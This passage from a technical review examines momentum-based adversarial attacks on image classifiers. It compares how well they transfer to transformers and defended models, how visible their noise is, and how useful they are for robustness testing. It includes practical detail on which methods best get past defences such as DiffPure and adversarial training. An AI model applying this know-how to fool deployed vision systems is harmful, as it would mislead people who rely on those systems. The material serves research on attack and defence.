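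Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer steps of α/√*t*, which do not depend on the total number of steps *T* and let the attacker produce usable images at any point in a run. The total distance these steps can cover grows with *T*, so the attack needs clipping to keep the perturbation within ε. But any fixed α also works with clipping, as in Torchattacks. An attacker has to choose *T* in advance only when setting α = ε/*T*, and can avoid that rule while keeping the sign step.

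### Smaller steps where the direction keeps changing

The gradient relevance attack (GRA) keeps the sign but shortens the step for pixel values that repeatedly change direction. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues first measured how much of the perturbation limit existing attacks use. Across five attacks, including MI-FGSM, pixel values changed by an average of 10 to 11 grey levels out of a possible 16. More than 95% of pixel values kept moving throughout the attack, so the shortfall came from steps that cancelled each other.

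Zhu and colleagues also report that more than half of the signs were still changing at the end. The signs cannot have changed that often throughout the attack. A pixel value that reverses direction *f* times in ten steps ends at most 1.6(10 − *f*) from its original value, so an average change of 10 allows an average of at most 3.75 reversals out of a possible nine, or about 42%.

GRA multiplies a pixel value's step by 0.94 each time the sign of its accumulated gradient changes:

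$$m_{t+1,i} = \begin{cases} m_{t,i} & \text{if the sign is unchanged} \\ 0.94\, m_{t,i} & \text{if it changes} \end{cases} \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^*_t + \alpha\, m_{t+1} \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. The first nonzero gradient counts as a change from zero, which multiplies the step by 0.94, so the multiplier starts at 1/0.94 to make the first step exactly α. Three reversals shorten a step of 1.6 to 1.33, and nine, the maximum, shorten it to 0.92. These reductions are mild compared with the shrinking steps in convergence proofs, and a pixel value that never reverses keeps its full step to the end.

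GRA also changes the gradient itself. It computes the gradient *G* at the current image and the average $\bar G$ over 20 random neighbours, then combines them according to their cosine similarity *s*:

$$q_t = s\,G + (1 - s)\,\bar G$$

If *s* is 0.2, the neighbours' average gets 80% of the weight. This gives the current gradient less weight when it differs from those around it.

GRA averages 67.9% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, which also samples 20 neighbours, and 38.3% for MI-FGSM. Most of the gain over MI-FGSM probably comes from sampling neighbours rather than from the shorter steps. When Zhu and colleagues varied the shrinkage factor from 0.5 to 1, where the step does not shrink, average success changed by no more than about five points on normally trained victims and two on adversarially trained ones. The best results came near 0.94. GRA also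 samples up to 3.5ε from the current image, compared with 1.5ε for VMI-FGSM.

### Scaling each pixel value by its history

Tao and colleagues (2023) approached the sign step by rewriting it as a division:

$$\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^2}}$$

The sign step can be seen as dividing each gradient entry by its current size alone. AdaGrad, a standard method for training models, divides by the root of the average squared gradient over all iterations, so an entry that is small compared with its past values produces a small step.

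AdaMSI-FGM, the attack by Long and colleagues, combines this scaling with Polyak's original form of momentum, which repeats part of the previous move:

$$x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^*_t + \alpha_t \frac{d_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \xi_t} + b_t\,(x^*_t - x^*_{t-1})\Big\}, \qquad b_t = \frac{s_{t-1}}{s_t + 1}, \quad s_t = \lambda^{t/2}\,\|d_t\|_1$$

Here *d* is the current gradient, *v* is the average of its squares so far, and ξ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The momentum weight *b* adapts to the gradient's size, so it also depends on the units of the image. With λ = 0.6, two successive gradients with an L1 norm of 10 give a weight of 1.11 at the second iteration, while two with a norm of 0.1 give 0.07. Changing the pixel range from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every gradient by 255, which can change the attack considerably, whereas MI-FGSM prevents this by normalising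 the gradient.

For convex problems, Long and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best value over *T* iterations grows no faster than √*T*, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The proof requires $\alpha_t$ to fall over time, so it does not cover the attack they tested, which keeps $\alpha_t$ constant at a tenth of a grey level.

The comparison of AdaMSI-FGM with MI-FGSM used four surrogates. AdaMSI-FGM did better in all twelve tests on adversarially trained victims, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. On other normally trained networks, it did better in six of twelve tests, worse in five and the same in one. Its success rate was slightly lower on all four surrogates, even though it is meant to optimise their loss more effectively.

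AdaMI, from the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, stays closer to MI-FGSM. It keeps the accumulated gradient and divides it by a running average of its own squares:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu_t\, g_t + \hat g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta\, v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2$$

$$x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^*_t + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt t}\,\frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\Big\}$$

The squares, roots and division apply to each pixel value separately, δ is again a tiny number, and *t* starts at 1. When β = 0, the division gives the sign again, but the steps still shrink.

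With β = 0.5, a pixel value whose accumulated entries are 0.8 and then 0.1 takes a first step of 1.41α and a second of only 0.17α, because 0.1 is small compared with the entry before it. A pixel value with entries of 0.008 and 0.001 would take almost the same two steps. AdaMI therefore adjusts for changes in one pixel value's gradient over time, but it does not restore the differences between pixel values that the sign discards. The fixed-scale method of Cheng and colleagues does restore those differences.

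### What the AdaMI theorem assumes

The theorem covers concave losses, steps of α/√*t* and a momentum weight that decays as $\mu_t = \mu\lambda^{t-1}$, with λ below 1. It bounds how far the loss at the average image $\bar x_T$, taken over all iterations, can fall short of the maximum:

$$J(x^{\max}) - J(\bar x_T) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \|g_{1:T,i}\|_2}{T}\right)$$

Here $g_{1:T,i}$ lists the entries for pixel value *i* over all *T* iterations. In the worst case, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.

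Tao and colleagues justify the concavity assumption by noting that a successful attack raises the loss and that the permitted region is small, but neither fact makes the loss concave. The slope of a concave function never increases along a straight line. The slope of the cross-entropy loss often does increase at first, because the gradient grows as the surrogate's confidence in the correct label falls. Even for logistic regression, the simplest classifier discussed above, the loss is convex in the pixel values, so the theorem does not apply.

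The theorem also concerns the average of all the images, while AdaMI returns the last one. The experiments set λ to 0.999, so the momentum weight falls by less than 1% over ten iterations. In the proof for a simplified version without the adaptive scaling, one term of the bound contains 1/(1 − λ)², which is a million at this setting. The guarantee is too loose to be useful for a ten-step attack.

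### Convergence and transfer

The experiments are better evidence for AdaMI than the theorem is. The table gives success rates for attacks made on ResNet-34 with ε = 8/255. APGD is a PGD variant that adapts its step size to the progress of the optimisation. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of original and adversarial images, and lower values suggest a less noticeable change.

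| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-S | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 24.9% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| APGD | 20.8% | 22.2% | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4% | 28.4% | 8.9% | 13.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 30.3 |
| AdaMI | 38.4% | 51.5% | 19.1% | 34.6 |

AdaMI beats MI-FGSM on all three, but on Inception v3 the difference is only 16 images in 1,000. Its FID is 14% higher, so some of the gain may come from a more noticeable perturbation. Tao and colleagues also chose β by a search that took transfer into account, which gives AdaMI a further advantage. The same scaling adds even less to some stronger attacks. On Inception v3, it raises VMI-FGSM from 48.4% to 49.0% and PGN from 59.5% to 59.9%.

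Wang and colleagues hold that faster convergence goes with better transfer. Their benchmark gives this limited support, with AdaMSI-FGM averaging 39.9% and MI-FGSM 38.3%. In tests by Tao and colleagues, AdaMI also raises the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM. But the table shows that better optimisation may improve transfer very little. Using AdaGrad instead of I-FGSM adds 0.8 points on Inception v3, and APGD adds 0.2, while momentum, which has no convergence guarantee, adds 16.2.

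Tao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer depends on more than good optimisation, and they consider AdaMI particularly suitable for white-box attacks. Their tests on visual questions fit that description. With extracted text in the prompt, AdaMI reduced PrismVLM's accuracy to 24.5%, while MI-FGSM reduced it to 31.6%. AdaMI also improved transfer between traffic-sign classifiers, but unevenly. Its success rate was 32.3% on VGG-16, compared with 23.9% for MI-FGSM, but only 9.5% on ResNet-101, compared with 8.2%.

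## Where MI-FGSM falls short

MI-FGSM works best when the victim is an undefended convolutional network and the attacker will accept any wrong label. Its success rate falls sharply if the victim has a different architecture or a strong defence, or if the attacker needs a particular label. By some measures, its noise is easier to notice than I-FGSM's. MI-FGSM is also a weak test of a model's robustness.

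### Transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines them through attention, which can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. A perturbation fitted to one kind of network therefore goes through quite different calculations in the other.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images that MI-FGSM made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, also a convolutional network, 57.9% of the time, but fooled ViT only 14.5% of the time. The averages in the table are calculated from the published rates.

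| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other convolutional networks, average | 45.2% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| Four transformers, average | 16.0% | 12.3% | 22.8% |

Momentum multiplies I-FGSM's average success rate by a similar factor on the transformers (1.9) and the convolutional networks (1.7), but I-FGSM's rate is much lower on the transformers to begin with.

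The benchmark's rates include images that the victim would have misclassified without an attack. An attack rarely corrects a mistake, so I-FGSM's 7.5% is a rough upper limit on ViT's error rate for clean images. Such errors could make up about half of MI-FGSM's 14.5%. They can't explain the gap between architectures, though, because Tao and colleagues (2025) also found one using only images that their models classified correctly. With a ResNet-34 surrogate and ε = 8/255, MI-FGSM succeeded on 47.2% of these images against VGG-16, but on 17.4% against ViT-S and 12.3% against ConViT-B, another transformer.

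Swin, the easiest of the benchmark's four transformers to fool, limits attention to local windows and builds up larger features layer by layer, much as a convolutional network does. This fits the idea that similar designs share weaknesses. But the four models differ in other ways, including their training, so their ranking is only suggestive evidence for that idea.

An attacker who expects the target to be a transformer can use one as the surrogate. Token gradient regularization, for example, rescales the gradients inside ViT and masks their most extreme entries. In the benchmark, its images fooled Swin 75.1% of the time, PiT 61.3%, and VGG-16 80.3%. The benchmark doesn't include plain MI-FGSM with ViT as the surrogate, so we can't tell how much of this success comes from the surrogate and how much from the altered gradients. A transformer surrogate isn't essential, since most of the images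 OPS made on ResNet-50 also fooled ViT.

### Defended victims

The benchmark also tested five defences. The table adds the translation-invariant method (TIM), which smooths the gradient before the MI-FGSM update.

| Defence | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 56.6% |
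| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 25.4% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 32.3% |

Most of MI-FGSM's 40.6% success rate against the adversarially trained model is probably ordinary error, even though the rate is higher than against any of the transformers. VMI-FGSM, which more than doubles MI-FGSM's rate on ViT, scores only 41.9% on this model, and I-FGSM, the weakest attack on ViT, still scores 39.7%. That the rates vary so little with the strength of the attack suggests the model would misclassify nearly 40% of the images even without an attack.

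Wang and colleagues do not report the model's error rate on clean images. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) report that their own adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 39.4% of clean ImageNet images. That is a different model, trained by a different procedure, but it shows that an error rate near 40% is plausible. The lowest score of any untargeted attack on the benchmark's model is 38.4%. If that were the model's clean error rate, MI-FGSM would have caused only about 22 new errors in 1,000 images.

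The same caution applies to randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common label. FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score within 1.2 points of one another against this defence.

MI-FGSM succeeds on only 17.9% of images against the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), though this is three times I-FGSM's rate. HGD is a network that cleans the image before the classifier receives it. An ordinary denoiser learns to restore the original pixel values, but the small errors it leaves can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. HGD instead learns to bring the classifier's later-layer outputs for the cleaned image closer to those for the original.

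DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn random noise into images step by step. It first adds enough noise to the input to mask the adversarial perturbation while leaving the main content recognisable. It then denoises the image with the diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. Against DiffPure, MI-FGSM scores 13.3%, less than FGSM's 15.8%, perhaps because FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε and so more of its perturbation survives.

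TIM more than doubles MI-FGSM's success rate against DiffPure, probably because random noise differs from pixel to pixel and so hides fine patterns better than smooth ones spread over many pixels. PI-FGSM, which spreads part of the perturbation over neighbouring pixels, does better still, at 38.3%. However, TIM does worse than MI-FGSM on PiT, Visformer and Swin, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has such a defence faces a trade-off.

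All of these tests used gradients from an undefended ResNet-50. Dong and colleagues had fooled held-out adversarially trained networks in 23% to 40% of cases, but their surrogates included other adversarially trained networks. In the benchmark, the surrogate also seems to matter a great deal. The distribution relevant attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate and normally uses the MI-FGSM loop, reaches 70.8% on the adversarially trained model and 75.3% on DiffPure.

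### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training can also make a model a more dangerous surrogate. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16.

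The experiments used momentum integrated gradients (MIG) instead of MI-FGSM. MIG keeps the MI-FGSM loop but averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies each entry of the average by the corresponding pixel value. The table gives the victim models' accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower figures mean better transfer. Each figure is an average over 32 surrogate-victim pairs.

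| Surrogate | Standard victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, by about 6 points for standard victims and 35 points for adversarially trained ones. The 48.1% figure also overstates the damage from standard surrogates, because the 36 adversarially trained models already made many mistakes on clean images, where their accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 72.4%.

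Awad and colleagues attribute the result to the features the networks use. They mapped which parts of an image most influenced DenseNet-121. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should affect other networks that recognise it by shape. The explanation is reasonable, but a few example maps aren't enough to establish it.

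Awad and colleagues obtained the 13.2% figure by attacking robust models with perturbations of 16 grey levels, after training those models against perturbations of at most 2. The figure therefore shows little about transfer within the range the training was meant to cover, and it may not hold for models trained against larger perturbations. Their broader warning, that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates, depends on how well such attacks work against the models people deploy.

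The experiments did not test MI-FGSM itself. MIG differs from MI-FGSM only in how it computes each gradient, so robust surrogates probably help MI-FGSM too, though perhaps not by the same amount. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture may not need a robust surrogate. Attacks made on standard surrogates also transferred well between closely related models, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201.

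### Reaching a chosen label

On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, but a targeted attack needs one specific label. An untargeted attack on an image of a dog may only need to damage the features that identify dogs, many of which different networks share. A targeted attack with the label "aeroplane" has to add features that the victim associates with aeroplanes. The attacker can also lower the surrogate's loss by adding a pattern that only the surrogate associates with that label, and such a pattern won't transfer.

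The benchmark allows 300 iterations for targeted attacks instead of 10. Wang and colleagues present this as common practice and give no further reason. A plausible reason is that the surrogate may output the chosen label after a few steps based on evidence that is weak or peculiar to it, and further steps can add features that other networks also recognise. Long runs made untargeted I-FGSM transfer worse, but a targeted attack has to build more features because it must produce a specific label.

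The step size stays at 1.6/255, so a pixel value could change by 480 grey levels in 300 steps. This is thirty times the limit, so the attack depends on clipping to stay within it. With μ = 1, the last gradient also has only 1/300 of the total weight.

Cross-entropy also causes a problem in long targeted runs. The gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, and normalisation compensates for this but can't correct the gradient's direction. By then the gradient mainly separates the chosen label from the labels that still have some probability on the surrogate, and another network may rank those labels differently. The logit attack, also run for 300 iterations, avoids this by raising the chosen label's logit directly.

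The benchmark has no targeted result for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. The closest result is for the plain ensemble, which uses the MI-FGSM loop by default. Its published average is 26.2%, but nearly all of that comes from the four convolutional networks used as surrogates in the untargeted ensemble test. On the other nine victims, the average is 0.3% (calculated) and the highest rate is 0.9%.

| Victim | Plain ensemble, untargeted | Plain ensemble, targeted |
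|---|---|---|
| ViT | 32.2% | 0.0% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 0.6% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 0.9% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| HGD | 63.0% | 0.1% |
| DiffPure | 20.6% | 0.0% |

The victim's errors on clean images hardly affect the targeted success rates, because it would rarely output the chosen label by accident. The near-zero rates also agree with the results of Dong and colleagues, who found weak targeted transfer even with six surrogates.

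Better methods can achieve targeted transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack reaches the chosen label for 22.8% of images on VGG-16 but only 2.4% on ViT. Clean feature mixup, which mixes features from other, unaltered images into those of the adversarial image, reaches 54.2% on VGG-16 and 21.6% on ViT. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, reaches 80.5% and 41.5%.

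L2T was not designed for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues write that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally outperform the others, but their results suggest the opposite. The four targeted designs average 20.7% and the five general ones 31.9% (calculated).

Most defences stop almost all of these attacks. Apart from HGD, they hold L2T's success rate below 3%. OPS is an exception, with a success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model and 39.1% on DiffPure. It reaches only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16, which is odd for a transfer attack, so an independent test would be useful.

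### How visible the noise is

Two attacks with the same ε can produce noise that differs greatly in visibility. Tao and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers normally use to judge generated images. An image-recognition network, usually Inception v3, turns every image into a list of features. The calculation then compares the means *m* and the covariance matrices *C* of these features in two sets of images:

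$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is 0 when the two sets are identical. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the original images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the adversarial images had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, the FID would be 1 + 4 = 5.

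The table gives results for ResNet-34 as the surrogate and ε = 8/255, half the usual limit.

| Attack | Success on Inception v3 | FID |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 20.7% | 10.1 |
| I-FGSM | 20.6% | 11.7 |
| PGD | 20.5% | 13.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8% | 30.3 |
| PGN | 59.5% | 56.4 |
| NCS | 62.8% | 60.7 |
| RAP | 50.3% | 68.0 |
| ANDA | 62.4% | 78.8 |

MI-FGSM's FID is 2.6 times I-FGSM's, and NCS's is twice MI-FGSM's. One cause is that momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions, so more pixel values end up close to the perturbation limit. But better transfer does not always mean a higher FID. PGN transfers better than reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) and has a lower FID. ANDA and NCS transfer equally well to Inception v3, but their FIDs differ by 18 points.

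FID may exaggerate the differences a person would see. If its features come from Inception v3, an attack that transfers well to that network changes the features FID compares, so the attack's score would rise even if the noise looked no worse. FID also scores a whole set of images, so it doesn't show which ones look suspicious.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) avoids the first problem because it works directly on pixel values. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Stealth Preservation*, define it for an original *x* and its adversarial version *x*\* as

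$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\,m_x m_{x^*} + c_1)\,(2\,s_{xx^*} + c_2)}{(m_x^2 + m_{x^*}^2 + c_1)\,(s_x^2 + s_{x^*}^2 + c_2)}$$

Here *m* is a mean, *s* with one subscript is a standard deviation, and $s_{xx^*}$ is the covariance between the two images. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable. A score of 1 means the images are identical.

SSIM penalises noise more in smooth areas. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 10 that is uncorrelated with the image and leaves the mean of each patch unchanged. Ignoring the constants in SSIM, a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 5 scores 2 × 25 / (25 + 125) = 0.33, while a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 50 scores 5,000 / 5,100 = 0.98. A person would also notice the noise more easily in the sky.

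For one example from CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, Zhang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.61 for PGD and 0.64 for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore did slightly better, the reverse of the FID ranking. One example doesn't outweigh an average over 1,000 images, but it is a reason not to rely on a single measure.

Their own attack, the mask momentum iterative attack, scored 0.81. In each iteration, it adds up the absolute gradient entries of each pixel's three colour channels and changes only the pixels with the largest totals. This removes some of the visible change that the sign step makes to pixels that barely affect the loss.

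Zhang and colleagues also report a score that combines attack success with stealth. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, the masked attack scored 56.5, compared with 38.6 for MI-FGSM and 24.5 for FGSM. But the masked attack also averages gradients over transformed images, so its higher score isn't due to the mask alone. On four adversarially trained victims, FGSM scored higher than MI-FGSM with either ResNet-50 or Inception v3 as the surrogate.

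None of this settles whether MI-FGSM is worse than I-FGSM for an attacker who must avoid notice. Dong and colleagues' results suggest that such an attacker could run MI-FGSM at a smaller ε and still match I-FGSM's transfer. A fair test would adjust ε until both attacks had the same FID or SSIM and then compare how well they transfer.

### Testing a model's robustness

Developers also attack their own models, with full access to the gradients, to measure their robustness. On undefended models, these tests can't distinguish good attacks from mediocre ones. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, PGD fooled the ResNet-34 surrogate on 98.7% of images, I-FGSM and AutoAttack on 99.6%, and MI-FGSM on 100%.

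When MI-FGSM fails against a defended model, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change in a pixel value then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. MI-FGSM can't normalise a zero gradient, so the attack fails and the model looks robust. An attacker who computed the gradient as if the rounding were absent might fool it easily. Awad and colleagues point out that early defences often hid gradients in this way and that later attacks adapted to these defences defeated them.

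Auto-PGD (APGD), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, deals with a simpler cause of failure, a badly chosen step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. APGD, which is used for robustness testing, also uses momentum, in Polyak's original form, but MI-FGSM lacks its shrinking steps.

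AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of APGD with different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth searches at random without gradients, which makes it useful against defences that hide them, such as the rounding example. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, since a fifth attack might succeed on some of the remaining images.

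An attack that is good for testing robustness may not transfer well. In Tao and colleagues' test, AutoAttack's images fooled Inception v3 in 20.7% of cases, compared with 36.8% for MI-FGSM's. An attack that transfers well may also be a poor robustness test, so MI-FGSM's strength in black-box attacks is no reason to prefer it for evaluating a model.

Awad and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained models directly with MIG and with 20 iterations of PGD. ResNet-50's accuracy was as follows.

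| ε in grey levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 45.3% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy under MIG | 48.3% | 37.4% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 16.1% |

PGD lowered accuracy more than MIG in 179 of the 180 combinations of model and perturbation limit. Testing ResNet-50 at ε = 5 with MIG alone would have given about twice the accuracy that remained under PGD. The PGD results used 50,000 images and the MIG results 1,600, but a gap of 8 points is too large to be sampling error. Awad and colleagues also used a faster version of MIG that reused gradients from ε = 5 at the smaller limits. That can't explain the result at ε = 5, where the faster version is identical to standard MIG.

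The comparison doesn't isolate momentum, because MIG also averages its gradients over darkened copies of the image. That averaging may be better suited to transfer than to attacking the surrogate itself. Still, the comparison shows that an attack built on the MI-FGSM loop can transfer well but make a model look more robust than it is. It is also consistent with the tests on visual questions, in which MI-FGSM and PGD did about equally well with full access to the models.

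The 2022 conference paper *Momentum Iterative Gradient Sign Method Outperforms PGD Attacks* compares ways of training a robust model, not ways of attacking one, so it doesn't contradict the previous point, although its title seems to. Mohandas, Manwani and Dhulipudi trained networks on examples made with momentum and on examples made with PGD, then attacked both with 50 iterations of PGD from ten random starts, at ε = 8/255.

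| Examples used in training | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 47.53% | 24.6 min |
| PGD | 49.75% | 89.6 min |
| Momentum, with perturbations carried over | 50.59% | 47 min |

The time saving is considerable, but the gain in accuracy over PGD is only 0.84 points. If Mohandas and colleagues used the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

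Momentum also contributed little to the training method, which starts each batch of images from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Resetting the accumulated gradient between batches lowered accuracy only from 50.59% to 50.39%, while resetting the perturbation instead lowered it to 0%. The best decay factor was 0.1, which leaves very little momentum, and raising it to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 49.19%. PGD was the only attack used to measure robustness, so the trained models might have done worse against AutoAttack.
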